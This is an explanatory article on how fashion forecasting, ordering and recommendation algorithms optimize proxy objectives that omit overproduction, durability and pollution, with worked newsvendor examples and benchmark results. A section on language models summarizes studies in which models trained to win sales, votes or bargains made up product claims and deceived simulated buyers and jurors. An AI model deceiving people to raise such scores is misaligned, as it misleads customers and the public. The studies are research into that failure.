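# Fashion algorithms whose objectives leave out overproduction and waste

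## What fashion optimizers aim at and what they leave out

Clothing companies use algorithms at almost every stage of their business, from spotting trends and generating designs to deciding how many units to order and ranking products in an online shop. Most of these programs are optimizers, which means that an engineer picks a number, called the objective, and builds or trains the program to maximize or minimize it. For a demand forecast, the objective is usually the forecast's error; for a shop's ranking, it is clicks or purchases; and for a factory schedule, it is often a number of days.

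None of these numbers fully measures what people want. A retailer wants to stay profitable for years, shoppers want clothes they will wear, and people who live downstream of a dye works want clean water. A proxy objective is a measurable objective that stands in for what people want but covers only part of it. Some of what a proxy omits eventually affects the retailer, which then has a reason to fix it. The rest are externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a decision and are not in the price. Clothing has large externalities. Dyeing and finishing textiles causes about 20% of the world's water pollution, according to a European Parliament figure cited by Papavassilopoulos, Hanasusanto and Wang (2025) in *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty*, and the textiles that Europeans consumed in 2020 caused about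 270 kg of CO2 emissions per person.

### One T-shirt, from trend to landfill

A mid-sized European chain developing a printed T-shirt, for example, might start with software that counts how often a color or cut appears in searches and online photographs, then forecasts its popularity. The software is trained to minimize the gap between projected and actual popularity. An image generator, trained to produce pictures that resemble existing product photographs, then creates dozens of variants, and a designer (or a second model that predicts sales) picks a few. The amount of dye a print needs affects neither the forecasting error nor the measure of resemblance used to train the image generator.

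Next the chain has to guess how many shirts to make, and a new shirt has no sales history. *On the use of learning-based forecasting methods for ameliorating fashion business processes* (Skenderi, Joppi and colleagues, 2022) reviews models that instead learn from how similar older products sold, using the new product's photograph, written attributes, release date and Google search trends. Researchers score these models by weighted mean absolute percentage error, which is the sum of the misses across all products, ignoring whether each forecast was too high or too low, divided by total sales. On Visuelle, a public dataset of one fast-fashion company's real sales, the best model in the review had misses totaling 52.4% of sales.

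Even so, forecasts of this quality save money. On the same data, ordering by a typical supply-chain rule would have left the company $683,372 worse off than ordering from a forecast, and improving the error score by about five points saved more than $156,942. But the error score is the same whether a forecast is ten shirts too high or ten too low, even though only the high forecast leads to unsold shirts.

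The chain uses the forecast to calculate the order that maximizes expected profit. The chain or its supplier then buys fabric, and cutting software arranges the pattern pieces on the cloth to leave as little scrap as possible. Because cloth costs money, the firm's objective and the environmental one largely coincide at this step. In the sewing factory, scheduling software is designed to shorten lead time (the days from order to delivery) or lower the cost per piece.

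Once the shirt goes on sale, a recommender determines which customers see it. Skenderi and colleagues propose counting a recommendation as correct if the customer later buys the item; many shops also train their recommenders on clicks. After two weeks, a second forecast uses the early sales to guide restocking. On a version of Visuelle broken down by shop, a model given two weeks of sales predicted the remaining ten with an error of about 32%. When it predicted one week at a time, the error was about 23%. If the shirt sells slowly, a pricing program cuts the price to raise revenue or sell-through, the share of stocked units sold in a given period.

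The European Environment Agency puts the average return rate for clothing bought online in Europe at 20%, and buyers blame poor fit or style for 70% of returns. The British Fashion Council estimates that processing a return costs the retailer 55% to 75% of the product's price. Retailers therefore have a financial reason to build size-advice tools, and one large online shop saw size-related returns fall by 10% on items that carried such advice. A returned garment may be put back on sale at full price, sent to a discount channel, charity or middleman, or shredded, depending mostly on whether its resale value covers the cost of handling it. The agency estimates that 22–43% of returned online clothing is destroyed.

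Europe exports a large share of its unsold clothing, mostly to Africa and Asia, officially for reuse or recycling. There are signs that much of what goes to Africa ends up in open dumps or is burned outdoors. By then the clothing has left the retailer's accounts, so the retailer's algorithms no longer apply to it.

### What a leftover shirt costs, and whom

Retailers have an incentive to avoid leftovers because unsold stock ties up money. "It is not in our interest to discard or destroy unsold goods," the British online retailer ASOS writes in *ESPR Reporting*, a disclosure under EU law. In March 2018 H&M reported $4.3 billion worth of unsold stock, according to Top Down Trading's *Infographic the extent of overproduction in the fashion industry*.

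An example shows how far that incentive goes. Suppose the T-shirt costs €4 to make and sells for €15. The chain orders 1,000 and sells 800, a sell-through of 80%. It has spent €800 on unsold shirts, so it will pay for a forecast that reduces this loss. But each missed sale would cost it €11 in profit, against €4 for each leftover shirt, so it makes sense for the chain to order more than it expects to sell. Vogue Philippines' *Why Are Billions Of Clothes Never Even Sold?* reports the same view from the trade, that selling out costs a business more than having extra stock to discount. The European Environment Agency adds that low wages in the producing countries and the falling cost per piece of long production runs also encourage larger orders.

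Write *q* for the number of shirts made and *D* for the demand, which the firm learns only later. Then

profit = 15 × min(*q*, *D*) − 4 × *q*

harm to others = *h* × *q*

where *h* is the damage per shirt from fiber production, dye effluent, emissions and eventual disposal, so far as nobody charges the firm for it. The first line is the chain's objective, and *h* is not in it. Nor is there any charge for getting rid of surplus. Papavassilopoulos and colleagues describe the standard model that their own work builds on, and in it the firm pays to make the surplus units and then discards them "at no cost".

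So the firm's loss depends on the 200 leftover shirts, while the harm to others depends on all 1,000. A better forecast brings *q* closer to *D*, which reduces both the loss and the harm if the firm has been over-ordering. A better recommender raises *D*. If the chain responds by making 1,500 shirts and sells 1,400, its sell-through rises to 93%, its leftovers fall by half, and its profit rises, but the harm to others grows by 50%.

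### Two meanings of overproduction

People who complain about overproduction in fashion may mean either of two quantities. Unsold stock consists of finished goods that a firm made and never sold. Total volume is all the units it made, sold or not. The 1,500-shirt order cuts the first and increases the second, and whether it counts as progress depends on which of them one set out to reduce. (Shein, the ultra-fast-fashion retailer, means unsold stock when it talks about its own overproduction.)

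Deadstock here means both unsold garments and raw material that the firm bought but never used, as it does in the work of Papavassilopoulos and colleagues. Many writers on fashion use the word for finished clothes alone, so two deadstock figures may not measure the same thing.

Companies tend not to separate unsold stock from total volume. ASOS describes a model called Test & React, in which it tests demand for a product before ordering in volume. That should reduce unsold stock. In the same description, ASOS attributes its commercial success to maximizing sales, which is a reason for total volume to go up. A study by the consultancy OC&C with WGSN, a company that sells trend forecasts, links less overproduction to larger buying budgets. As summarized in Home of Direct Commerce's *New study shows fashion forecasting tech can decrease overproduction*, buying closer to demand would cut overproduction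 by 5–15% depending on the product category, lower carbon emissions by about 3%, add one to three percentage points to margins, and increase open-to-buy, the budget a buyer has left for new stock. If buyers spend that extra budget on more clothes, the added production offsets part of the saving. WGSN has an interest in the 5–15% figure, but it had little reason to invent the larger budget, which is a selling point for retailers.

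Unsold stock is also the smaller part of textile waste. According to the European Environment Agency's *Management of used and waste textiles*, 82% of textile waste in the EU is clothing and other textiles that consumers have thrown away. Factory scrap and unsold goods make up the other 18%. Even if perfect forecasts eliminated unsold stock, more than four fifths of the waste would remain.

Yet total volume is the quantity we know least about. In *No One Knows How Many Clothes Are Made*, Good On You, which rates brands on ethics, found estimates between 80 and 150 billion garments a year, with no verifiable data behind them. In 2023, 88% of 250 of the largest brands did not disclose how much they produce. Fiber production is better documented. It rose from 8.3 kg per person worldwide in 1975 to 14.6 kg in 2022, though this includes fiber for carpets, curtains and all other products.

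According to an opinion piece in The Business of Fashion, an impact assessment should include unsold garments in the footprint of those sold. If a brand sells only half the T-shirts it makes, the assessment should assign each shirt sold the footprint of two.

### How much clothing goes unsold or is destroyed unused

The most careful public estimate for Europe comes from the European Environment Agency, which estimates that companies destroy 4–9% of all textile products put on the market before anyone uses them. "Destroy" includes recycling, since a recycler has to shred or take apart a new garment to recover its fiber. Based on the 6.6 million tonnes of textiles that the EU consumed in 2020, that is 264,000 to 594,000 tonnes a year. The agency's briefing draws on a longer report by its research consortium on the circular economy, *Volumes and destruction of returned and unsold textiles in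 Europe's circular economy*.

The estimate rests on limited data. Across the sources that the agency could find, an average of 21% of textile products went unsold, but the figures vary widely and come from companies' own reporting. About one fifth of the unsold goods were destroyed, which is 4.2% of all products and close to the bottom of the range. The 9% at the top seems to come from a different calculation. If shoppers return 20% of online purchases and 22–43% of those returns are destroyed, the result is 4.4–8.6% of online sales, but only about 11% of textiles and clothing were sold online in 2020. If that is where the 9% comes from, the 594,000-tonne estimate applies an online rate to the whole market, which makes it too high. The agency thinks its share is probably an underestimate, and a study for the European Commission by Romagnoli, Berlinghof and colleagues (2026) gives some support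 for this. It also starts from 21% unsold but says that up to half of that is destroyed, which would be about 10% of everything put on the market. The disagreement over whether one fifth or one half of unsold goods are destroyed matters more than the exact figures in the published range.

The climate estimate is even more uncertain. The agency multiplies the tonnage by 0.5 to 9.5 kg of CO2-equivalent per kilogram of fiber, which gives a range of 132,000 to 5.6 million tonnes. The estimate omits spinning, dyeing and sewing, so the agency expects the true figure to lie toward the upper end.

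Even official pages can misstate these numbers. The European Commission's *Ban on destruction of unsold clothes and shoes enters into application* (2026), which announced that large companies may no longer destroy such goods, gives the 4–9% correctly. The Commission's *New EU rules stop destruction unsold clothes and shoes* gives the figure as 4–9% of *unsold* textiles, which would be less than 2% of the market, and presents the 5.6 million tonnes of CO2 as if it were the central estimate.

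Sources other than Europe's official statistics usually claim that 30% of all clothes made are never sold, a figure that seems to have spread in 2018. Top Down Trading credits it to the Australasian Circular Textile Association, which launched only in 2019, according to FashionUnited's *Launch of Australasian Circular Textiles Association (ACTA) means business for sustainable fashion* (2019). Glossy's *How brands retailers and resellers are combating overproduction* (December 2018) credits "nearly 30 percent" to a report by ShareCloth, a retail software company. No survey, sample or method has turned up for the figure from either source.

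A related figure, 15 to 45 billion unsold garments a year, is most likely one guess multiplied by another. Vogue Philippines gives it alongside a total of 150 billion garments, and 15 and 45 billion are exactly 10% and 30% of that. The 10% has an equally informal precedent. In *What happens to clothing that goes unsold?*, Dean (2017) wrote that no one knows the true scale and supposed, for the sake of argument, a "generous" sell-through of 90%, leaving 10% unsold.

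The 40% figure has no traceable origin. Smith (2025), covering a trade fair's report in *New report urges industry overhaul to tackle overproduction crisis*, writes that "up to 40%" of garments remain unsold and often end up in landfill, incineration "or markdown bins". Since shoppers buy clothes from markdown bins, the figure may include clothes that sold only at a discount as well as clothes that never sold.

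Better data would have to come from the companies, which have mostly not disclosed it. *The Fashion Industry Strategically Stays Silent on Unsold Goods*, a study from Charles University in Prague, examined the sustainability reports of 95 companies that had signed the UN-backed fashion charter on climate and found that more than three quarters did not disclose what happens to their unsold products. EU law now requires companies to publish the number and weight of the unsold products they discard, and for most of them the first disclosures, covering financial year 2025, are due in 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's guide *Deep dive EU finalises new requirements for unsold consumer products under ESPR* (2026). Those figures will leave out products sold to a middleman, even if the middleman dumps them, and ASOS says that it still has to verify its assumptions about what its resellers do.

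## How optimization affects quantities missing from the objective

In the T-shirt example, the chain causes harm *h* with every shirt and never pays for it. The English economist Arthur Pigou analyzed this kind of harm in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He distinguished between an investment's private net product, which is the return to the investor, and its social net product, which is the return to everyone, counting damage to bystanders as a loss. Businesses base their decisions on the private return, so those decisions serve the public only to the extent that the two returns agree.

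Pigou argued that private and social returns diverge when a sale between two people helps or harms third parties, and no one pays for the benefit or compensates for the harm. One of his examples was factory smoke, which cost townspeople money through damage to buildings and extra lighting and laundry.

Suppose the T-shirt chain could sell one more batch, but only in an end-of-season sale at €5 a shirt. Each shirt costs €4 to make, so the chain earns €1 on it and orders the batch. If each shirt also does €3 of damage to other people (an invented figure), society is about €2 worse off per shirt, since shoppers who waited for the €5 price probably value the shirt at little more than that. Software that is better at finding such batches increases both the chain's profit and the damage. The chain and its customers cannot solve this by changing the terms of sale, because the people harmed are not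 part of the sale, so Pigou proposed taxes and subsidies instead.

Pigou did not count every loss to others as a social cost. When a better machine makes older ones unprofitable, their owners lose, but buyers gain at least as much from lower prices. By the same reasoning, the sales that an efficient clothing chain takes from its rivals are not an externality.

But Pigou made an exception that fits fashion well, using the example of a car. An enthusiast who wants "the very latest thing" gets hardly any pleasure from last year's model once a better one is out, so the profit on the new model overstates what it adds to people's satisfaction. The profit on a new clothing style is similarly overstated if the style makes the clothes people already own feel dated, and sales figures don't record that loss. Pigou expected the effect to be very slight when electric light replaced gas, but it is probably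 larger in a trade that sells novelty.

### Side effects and incomplete objectives

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates what it calls negative side effects with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can't list everything else in the room that the robot might damage. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives everything else a weight of zero, so the robot may do serious damage for a tiny gain at its task.

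"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding what economists call negative externalities, so a side effect that everyone likes doesn't need to be prevented. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the world already partly reflects what people want and disrupting it is likely to make it worse. That assumption is weaker for clothing, where the status quo already includes a lot of waste.

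The robot's designer wants the vase intact but forgot to mention it, while the factory owner may know about the smoke and have no financial reason to stop it. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare objectives to contracts, which always leave gaps because some terms cost too much to enforce. They argue that designers routinely cannot write a perfect objective, and should plan for the gaps instead of treating them as mistakes.

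A clothing company's objective can omit a quantity for two reasons. Managers may want durable shirts but have no program that measures durability. The objective can also omit dye effluent because the company doesn't have to pay for the harm it does, and a more careful engineer will not fix that unless somebody makes the company pay for the effluent or limits what it may release.

### What happens when optimization continues

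Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked how much people lose as a program keeps optimizing an incomplete objective. In their model, people value *L* different quantities, such as the revenue, variety and social effects of a website. More of each is better, but a shared limit on resources prevents people from having unlimited amounts of everything. The designer writes a proxy objective that counts only *J* of these quantities, where *J* < *L*. The program then changes the world step by step within the resource limit, moving the proxy toward its highest possible value. Each quantity has a minimum possible value.

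Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted quantity ends at its floor. The proof is that if an omitted quantity were still above its floor, the program could reduce it slightly and raise the proxy by using the freed resources to increase a quantity the proxy includes. The process would therefore not have converged.

Ending at the floor may be harmless, if the floor is high enough. The second theorem says when it is not. It needs two conditions:

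- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at or above that level is compact, meaning closed and bounded.)
- At least one omitted quantity can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, maximizing the proxy eventually pushes people's utility below any given level, regardless of which quantities the designer chose or which algorithm does the optimizing. The first condition holds if each quantity has diminishing returns and a few technical assumptions are met.

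In a simple example, an optimizer splits ten units of effort between a garment's freshness *f* (how new it looks) and its durability *d*. The garment's true value to the wearer is √*f* + √*d*, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The proxy for this value is √*f* alone.

| Freshness *f* | Durability *d* | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
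| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Until *f* reaches 5, the proxy is a good guide, and a company that ran a trial in that range would conclude that its objective worked. By *f* = 8, the wearer is back at the starting value. Moving from 9 to 10 adds 0.16 to the proxy and subtracts 0.84 from the true value, but a manager who sees only freshness scores sees steady progress throughout.

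The loss stops at 3.16 because durability cannot fall below zero, so the example illustrates the first theorem. The unlimited losses in the second theorem require a quantity that can keep getting worse. A shirt that falls apart in its first wash is already close to the minimum durability, but carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is not close to any such limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two remedies. One is to freeze every omitted quantity, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the freshness example, this prevents all harm but also all progress, since the ten units are already in use and *f* can rise only if *d* falls. It is also hard in practice, because the list of quantities to freeze is long and partly unknown.

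Under the other remedy, the designer reviews the program at regular intervals and either changes the proxy or switches the program off. The proxy should count the quantities that currently add the most utility per unit of resources used. In the example, the program would pursue freshness until *f* reaches 5 and then stop. This works only if the program changes the world slowly relative to the time between reviews and never reduces an omitted quantity without gaining anything in return. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that combining the two remedies leads to the best attainable state. At each review, the designer lets the program trade the most valuable quantity against the least valuable one and freezes the rest.

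All this assumes a designer who can see the true value and wants to raise it. A retailer that reviews its algorithms every season by looking at profit will not notice harm to outsiders unless a penalty or constraint makes that harm affect profit.

In later theory, the danger depends on how capable the optimizer is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known cases of programs exploiting a flawed objective have been benign, and that it is unclear whether the worse scenarios in earlier work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, are easy to avoid. In their own model, simple or random behavior is safe, a fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe only when the optimizer is very capable, and limiting its capability by the right amount produces valuable results. Forecasting for new clothes, with errors that add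 up to about half of sales, is far from that level of capability. In practice, a retailer needs to know whether raising its proxy still raises the true value.

A proxy can fail by rewarding the wrong thing as well as by omitting the right one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a small reward for an intermediate step leaves the program stuck at that step. Clicks are an intermediate step for a shop that wants satisfied customers.

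### Which missing quantities get worse

The theorems assume that quantities left out of the objective compete with those in it for a shared resource. In a clothing company, some omitted quantities do, while others improve along with the objective or are unaffected by it.

Unsold stock and fabric offcuts mostly shrink as the objective improves, because both cost the chain money. The exception is spare stock the chain buys to avoid missing sales.

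The pollution from a dye has no effect on the accuracy of a trend forecast, and better forecasts do not make the dye any cleaner. But optimization can still increase pollution when the objective omits it. Suppose a purchasing program minimizes cost and can choose between two dyes that look the same. If their prices are equal, it might pick either, but if the dirtier dye is a cent cheaper, it will pick that one every time.

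Emissions fall into more than one category. Better forecasts reduce the emissions from unsold shirts, but not the emissions from making each shirt. A program that raises sales also raises total emissions, as with the 1,500-shirt order, unless production becomes cleaner or the new shirts replace others that would have been made anyway.

Durability is the omitted quantity most likely to suffer. Denser fabric and stronger seams cost more, shoppers cannot see them in an online photograph, and a shirt that lasts twice as long delays the next purchase. A brand that relies on a reputation for durable clothes has the opposite incentive. Returns do little to penalize flimsy garments, because most garments wear out long after the return period.

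### Language models trained to win customers

One experiment directly tested whether training for commercial success worsens something the objective leaves out, in this case honesty rather than waste. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For the sales task, they trained the models on 1,024 Amazon descriptions of electronic goods and tested them on another 1,024. A model wrote two pitches for the same product, and 20 customers with different life stories, simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, gave their thoughts and each picked one.

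El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. In the choice-only method, it learned to imitate the pitch most customers preferred. In the text-feedback method, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. Finally, they used GPT-4o to check the messages for false claims and other faults.

The table gives some of the results. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

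| Task | Model and training | Gain | Share of messages with the fault, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | Misrepresentation: 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen, choice only | 0.1 | Misrepresentation: 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | Disinformation: 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen, choice only | 2.4 | Disinformation: 5.70% → 6.97% |
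| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | Disinformation: 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 | Disinformation: 7.78% → 5.53% |

In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material, while the trained model's pitch called it silicone, which the product description did not support. Across five kinds of fault and two models, faults became more common in nine of the ten combinations. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell as engagement rose, so a quantity left out of the objective sometimes improved with it.

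The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those two figures come from different training methods, and the paired election figures come from different models. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. When GPT-4o checked the untrained Llama three times, the misrepresentation rate ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, a wider spread than the increase itself. Qwen's misrepresentation grew more clearly, but its sales hardly improved.

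The sales evidence is stronger with a second set of simulated customers, whom El and Zou described by age, income and similar traits. With these customers, Llama with text feedback gained 7.1 points, and its misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. But with the same audience, election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

People also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the model became more persuasive to real readers, but the test did not measure whether it misled them. Nobody made, bought or discarded a product in the experiment, so it did not measure material waste, and its percentages cannot serve as estimates for clothing.

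Several later experiments found a similar pattern, though they used different designs and so are not replications. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials and rewarded them for changing a simulated juror's mind. Against a skeptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Logical argument was also associated with larger changes of mind, so the models could have improved honestly, but the reward did not distinguish logical argument from invention. Telling the models which tactics were acceptable helped at first, but the effect wore off during training. Penalties cut the bad tactics by more than half but made the models somewhat less persuasive.

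In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen trained an 8-billion-parameter model to increase its profit from bargaining. The model got better deals, but its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 4. One trained seller pushed the average price above what the goods were worth to the buyer. When the buyer and seller were trained together, they closed fewer deals, and their combined gains fell by up to 14% of the gains available. The researchers trained only one small model and used other language models to judge honesty.

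However, deception does not always help. In the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), models often deceived even before they had adapted to competition, and explicitly allowing them to deceive led to more fabrication but not more wins. The closest parallel to durability comes from *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), where agents in one condition came to use less text and give less accurate answers, although nobody had told them how payment worked.

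Market rules can also change the result. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated online sellers and found that adding warrants to a reputation system nearly eliminated deception when sellers faced high platform fees or financial distress. In a price war, deception returned to about its level with reputation alone, because thinner margins reduced the advantage of selling honestly.

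## Forecasting demand and choosing how much to make

Retailers usually have to order a new style months before they can sell it. *The Top-Dog Index* (2008) describes a fashion discounter whose suppliers took about three months to deliver, so the discounter never restocked anything that sold out. According to *Fashion Retail* (2019), design and production can take more than eight months, and merchandisers at many companies plan about six months ahead from their own reading of the market. *Explainable AI based Interventions for Pre-season Decision Making in Fashion Retail* (2020) reports that most people in the trade still estimate demand for a new product by averaging the sales of similar ones. It also reports that only 50–60% of products sell well at most fashion houses, which mark the rest down heavily.

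Automating the decision takes two programs, a forecasting model and an ordering rule that turns the forecast into a number of units to make.

### Forecasting a style that nobody has bought yet

To forecast sales of a new style, a model has to use the sales of older products. *New Fashion Products Performance Forecasting* (Avogaro, Capogrosso and colleagues, 2025) surveys this research. Its search of three databases for 2020 to 2024 found 61 records, of which only seven qualified, so the field is small.

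The simplest method finds the older products most similar to the new one, comparing either category, color and fabric or photographs, and averages their sales. This automates what merchandisers already do. Gradient boosting builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Recurrent neural networks predict one week at a time and use each prediction to make the next, so an early error affects the later predictions.

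Skenderi, Joppi and colleagues (2021), in *Well Googled is Half Done*, avoided that problem with a model called GTM-Transformer. One network, already trained on millions of ordinary images, turns the product's photograph into a list of numbers. A language model does the same for three words that give the product's category, main color and fabric. GTM-Transformer merges these lists with the release date into a single description of the product. It also takes in a year of Google search volumes for the three words, learns which weeks matter for that product, and forecasts 12 weeks of sales at once.

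For 231 of the 497 test products, the model gave the most weight to searches made 42 to 30 weeks before release, around the end of the same season a year earlier, rather than to more recent ones. The photograph was the most useful single input. Forecasts based on it alone had an error of 56.4% of sales, compared with 58.2% for search volumes alone and 62.6% for the product's text and release information alone. Using all the inputs together gave an error of 55.2%.

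Later models changed either the inputs or the method. *POP* (2022) starts from the product's photograph and searches the web for images of "fashionable" and "unfashionable" items from each of the preceding weeks. It then scores how closely the product resembles each week's fashionable images, and these scores form a popularity curve used in the forecast. *MDiFF* (2024) uses a diffusion model, the kind of program behind many image generators. The model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a sales curve. It generates 50 curves for each product, and a second network combines them into one.

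Researchers disagree on whether outside data improve forecasts. *MDiFF* suggests that Google search data are sometimes too noisy and make forecasts worse. Avogaro and colleagues conclude that models using only images and product data outperform those using outside sources, but the two most accurate models in their own table both use Google Trends.

### Results on a public benchmark

Researchers have tested most of these models on Visuelle, a dataset that Skenderi and colleagues built from the sales of the Italian company Nunalie. The dataset covers 5,577 products sold in 100 shops between October 2016 and December 2019. Models train on the older 5,080 products and forecast the first six weeks of sales for the newest 497. The table shows results collected by Avogaro and colleagues. The first score is the percentage error introduced earlier, and the second is the average error per product per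 week.

| Method | Misses as a share of sales | Average weekly miss (garments) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 64.1% | 35.0 |
| Average of products with similar photographs | 62.2% | 34.0 |
| Average of products with similar attributes | 59.8% | 32.7 |
| Best recurrent network | 59.5% | 32.3 |
| GTM-Transformer | 55.2% | 30.2 |
| MDiFF | 54.7% | 30.1 |
| Dif4FF (an extension of MDiFF) | 54.6% | 30.0 |
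| MuQAR (adds automatic image captions) | 52.6% | 28.7 |
| POP | 52.3% | 28.6 |

The most elaborate model's error is therefore about four garments a week, or one eighth, smaller than that of a simple average of similar products. The scores also overstate how accurately a buyer could have forecast demand when placing the first order. GTM-Transformer's 55.2% error was achieved with search data up to the release date, when that order is already in the shops. With only the data available when the company places the order, about two months earlier, the error was 56.8%.

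The newest results use Visuelle 2.0, a successor dataset that *The multi-modal universe of fast-fashion* introduced with 5,355 products over six seasons. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *EMP*, forecast a new product's sales from those of the ten older products that their model predicts will have the most similar sales curves. Over 12 weeks, their forecast errors totaled 90.9% of actual sales. Forecasting zero sales for every product in every week would have scored exactly 100%. All eight older models in their comparison scored above 100%, including POP at 123.3%.

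These numbers are not comparable with the first benchmark's, because the dataset and forecast horizon differ, and Park and colleagues changed one of POP's components when they rebuilt it. Even so, the best model on one version of a company's data did worse than a simple average of similar products on the next version, so a retailer can't assume that a published ranking will hold for its own catalog. On a private dataset of about 19,000 products from the Korean company TBH Global, the new model's errors added up to 77.2% of sales.

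### Errors that have no direction

Researchers train most of these models to minimize squared error, which is the average of the squares of the forecast's misses. Large misses count for more than small ones, but, as with the percentage error, it makes no difference whether the forecast was too high or too low. A model trained this way learns to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, while one trained on absolute error learns to predict the median. Neither measure includes the cost of a leftover shirt or the harm of making it.

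A symmetric error score doesn't show whether a model tends to forecast too much or too little. In *Deep Learning based Forecasting*, Kunz, Birr and colleagues (2023) compared the German online retailer Zalando's own model with a gradient-boosting program on ten weeks of German textile sales from 2022. The two models scored fairly close on the main error measure, at 0.449 and 0.489, but Zalando's model forecast about 5% too little on average, while the gradient-boosting program forecast almost 30% too much. Kunz and colleagues found this because they measured bias separately, as Skenderi and colleagues also did. A retailer that chose between two models on the error score alone could easily pick the one that overestimates.

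Zalando's measure also weights each product by its recommended price, because Zalando reasons that errors on expensive articles cost it more. A forecasting error on a €10 T-shirt therefore counts a tenth as much as the same error on a €100 jacket. This weighting reflects the money at stake but probably not the resources used, since the jacket is unlikely to have taken ten times as much water and dye to make.

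Papers on fashion forecasting often begin by discussing waste but then don't measure it. Avogaro and colleagues begin with overproduction, waste and harmful chemicals, but compare models only by forecast error. *Fashion Retail* links unsold stock to "considerable environmental damage", then produces point estimates of demand. *Product age based demand forecast model for fashion retail* (2020) repeats the untraceable figure that 30% of garments are never sold, but uses its forecasts to choose the products and quantities that maximize total revenue.

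Fewer errors may well mean less waste, but the link depends on how the company turns a forecast into an order.

### The newsvendor rule

Choosing one order quantity before demand is known is called the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must decide each morning how many papers to buy. Suppose a chain expects demand of 1,000 units for a new style, with a standard deviation of 300, so demand will fall between 700 and 1,300 about two times in three. The style sells for €30 and costs €8 to make. A clearance dealer will take leftovers for €2 each, their salvage value.

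The order size depends on two numbers. The loss per missed sale, *Cu* (for "underage"), is the profit the chain would have made, 30 − 8 = €22. The loss per leftover unit, *Co* (for "overage"), is what the chain paid minus what the dealer gives back, 8 − 2 = €6.

Now suppose the chain has ordered *q* units and is considering one more. The extra unit earns *Cu* if demand *D* turns out higher than *q*, and loses *Co* if it doesn't. Adding units pays until the expected gain and the expected loss are equal:

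*Cu* × P(*D* > *q*) = *Co* × P(*D* ≤ *q*)

Since the two probabilities add up to one, this gives

P(*D* ≤ *q*) = *Cu* / (*Cu* + *Co*)

Here the ratio is 22/28, or 78.6%, so the chain should order enough to cover demand 78.6% of the time. If demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), that point lies 0.79 standard deviations above the mean, and the order is about 1,237.

The expected number of leftovers is

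σ × [*z* × Φ(*z*) + φ(*z*)]

where σ is the standard deviation, *z* is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the order (0.79 here), Φ(*z*) is the share of the bell curve below that point, and φ(*z*) is the curve's height there. The result is about 274 units. So a chain that makes no mistakes, knows its odds exactly and follows the profit-maximizing rule still expects to have more than a fifth of its order left at the end of the season.

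If the chain fed a squared-error forecast directly into its purchasing system, it would order the mean, 1,000 units, and have only about 120 left over. Replacing the plain forecast with the newsvendor rule would raise expected profit by about €900 and more than double the leftovers. Improving the program increases waste here because its objective is profit. A charge on each leftover would raise *Co* and shrink the order.

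The rule needs a range of possible outcomes with probabilities, but most of the benchmark models output a single number. *MDiFF* combines its 50 sales curves into one forecast, although a buyer might have learned something about the risk from the spread among them. *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026) is part of a line of work that includes uncertainty in the forecast.

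*LLM-SAA* (Baek, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models could estimate the range of likely demand. Four models predicted the mean and standard deviation of weekly demand for each of 300 styles of H&M trousers, given the style's description and the sales figures of 100 other styles. Each prediction was judged by the order it would lead to, with separate costs for units short and units left over. When results were averaged over nearly every possible balance of the two costs, the language models did about as well as a baseline that used the pooled demand of all 300 styles. In the worst case for each style, they did much better.

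Two standard measures of how closely a predicted distribution matches the real one gave opposite results for the same trousers. In a separate test on choosing which kinds of sushi to offer, random rankings came closest to people's real preferences on one such measure but led to worse choices than the language models' rankings. Baek and colleagues conclude that how closely a prediction matches the data can be a poor guide to the quality of a decision, but their own measure counts only the retailer's costs.

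### When a better forecast means more clothes

Suppose the chain buys a forecasting system that cuts the standard deviation of its forecast error from 300 to 150. The table shows the effect at the €30 price and at €10, with the same cost, salvage value and average demand. At €10, a missed sale costs only €2 and a leftover still costs €6, so the chain makes enough to meet demand only 25% of the time.

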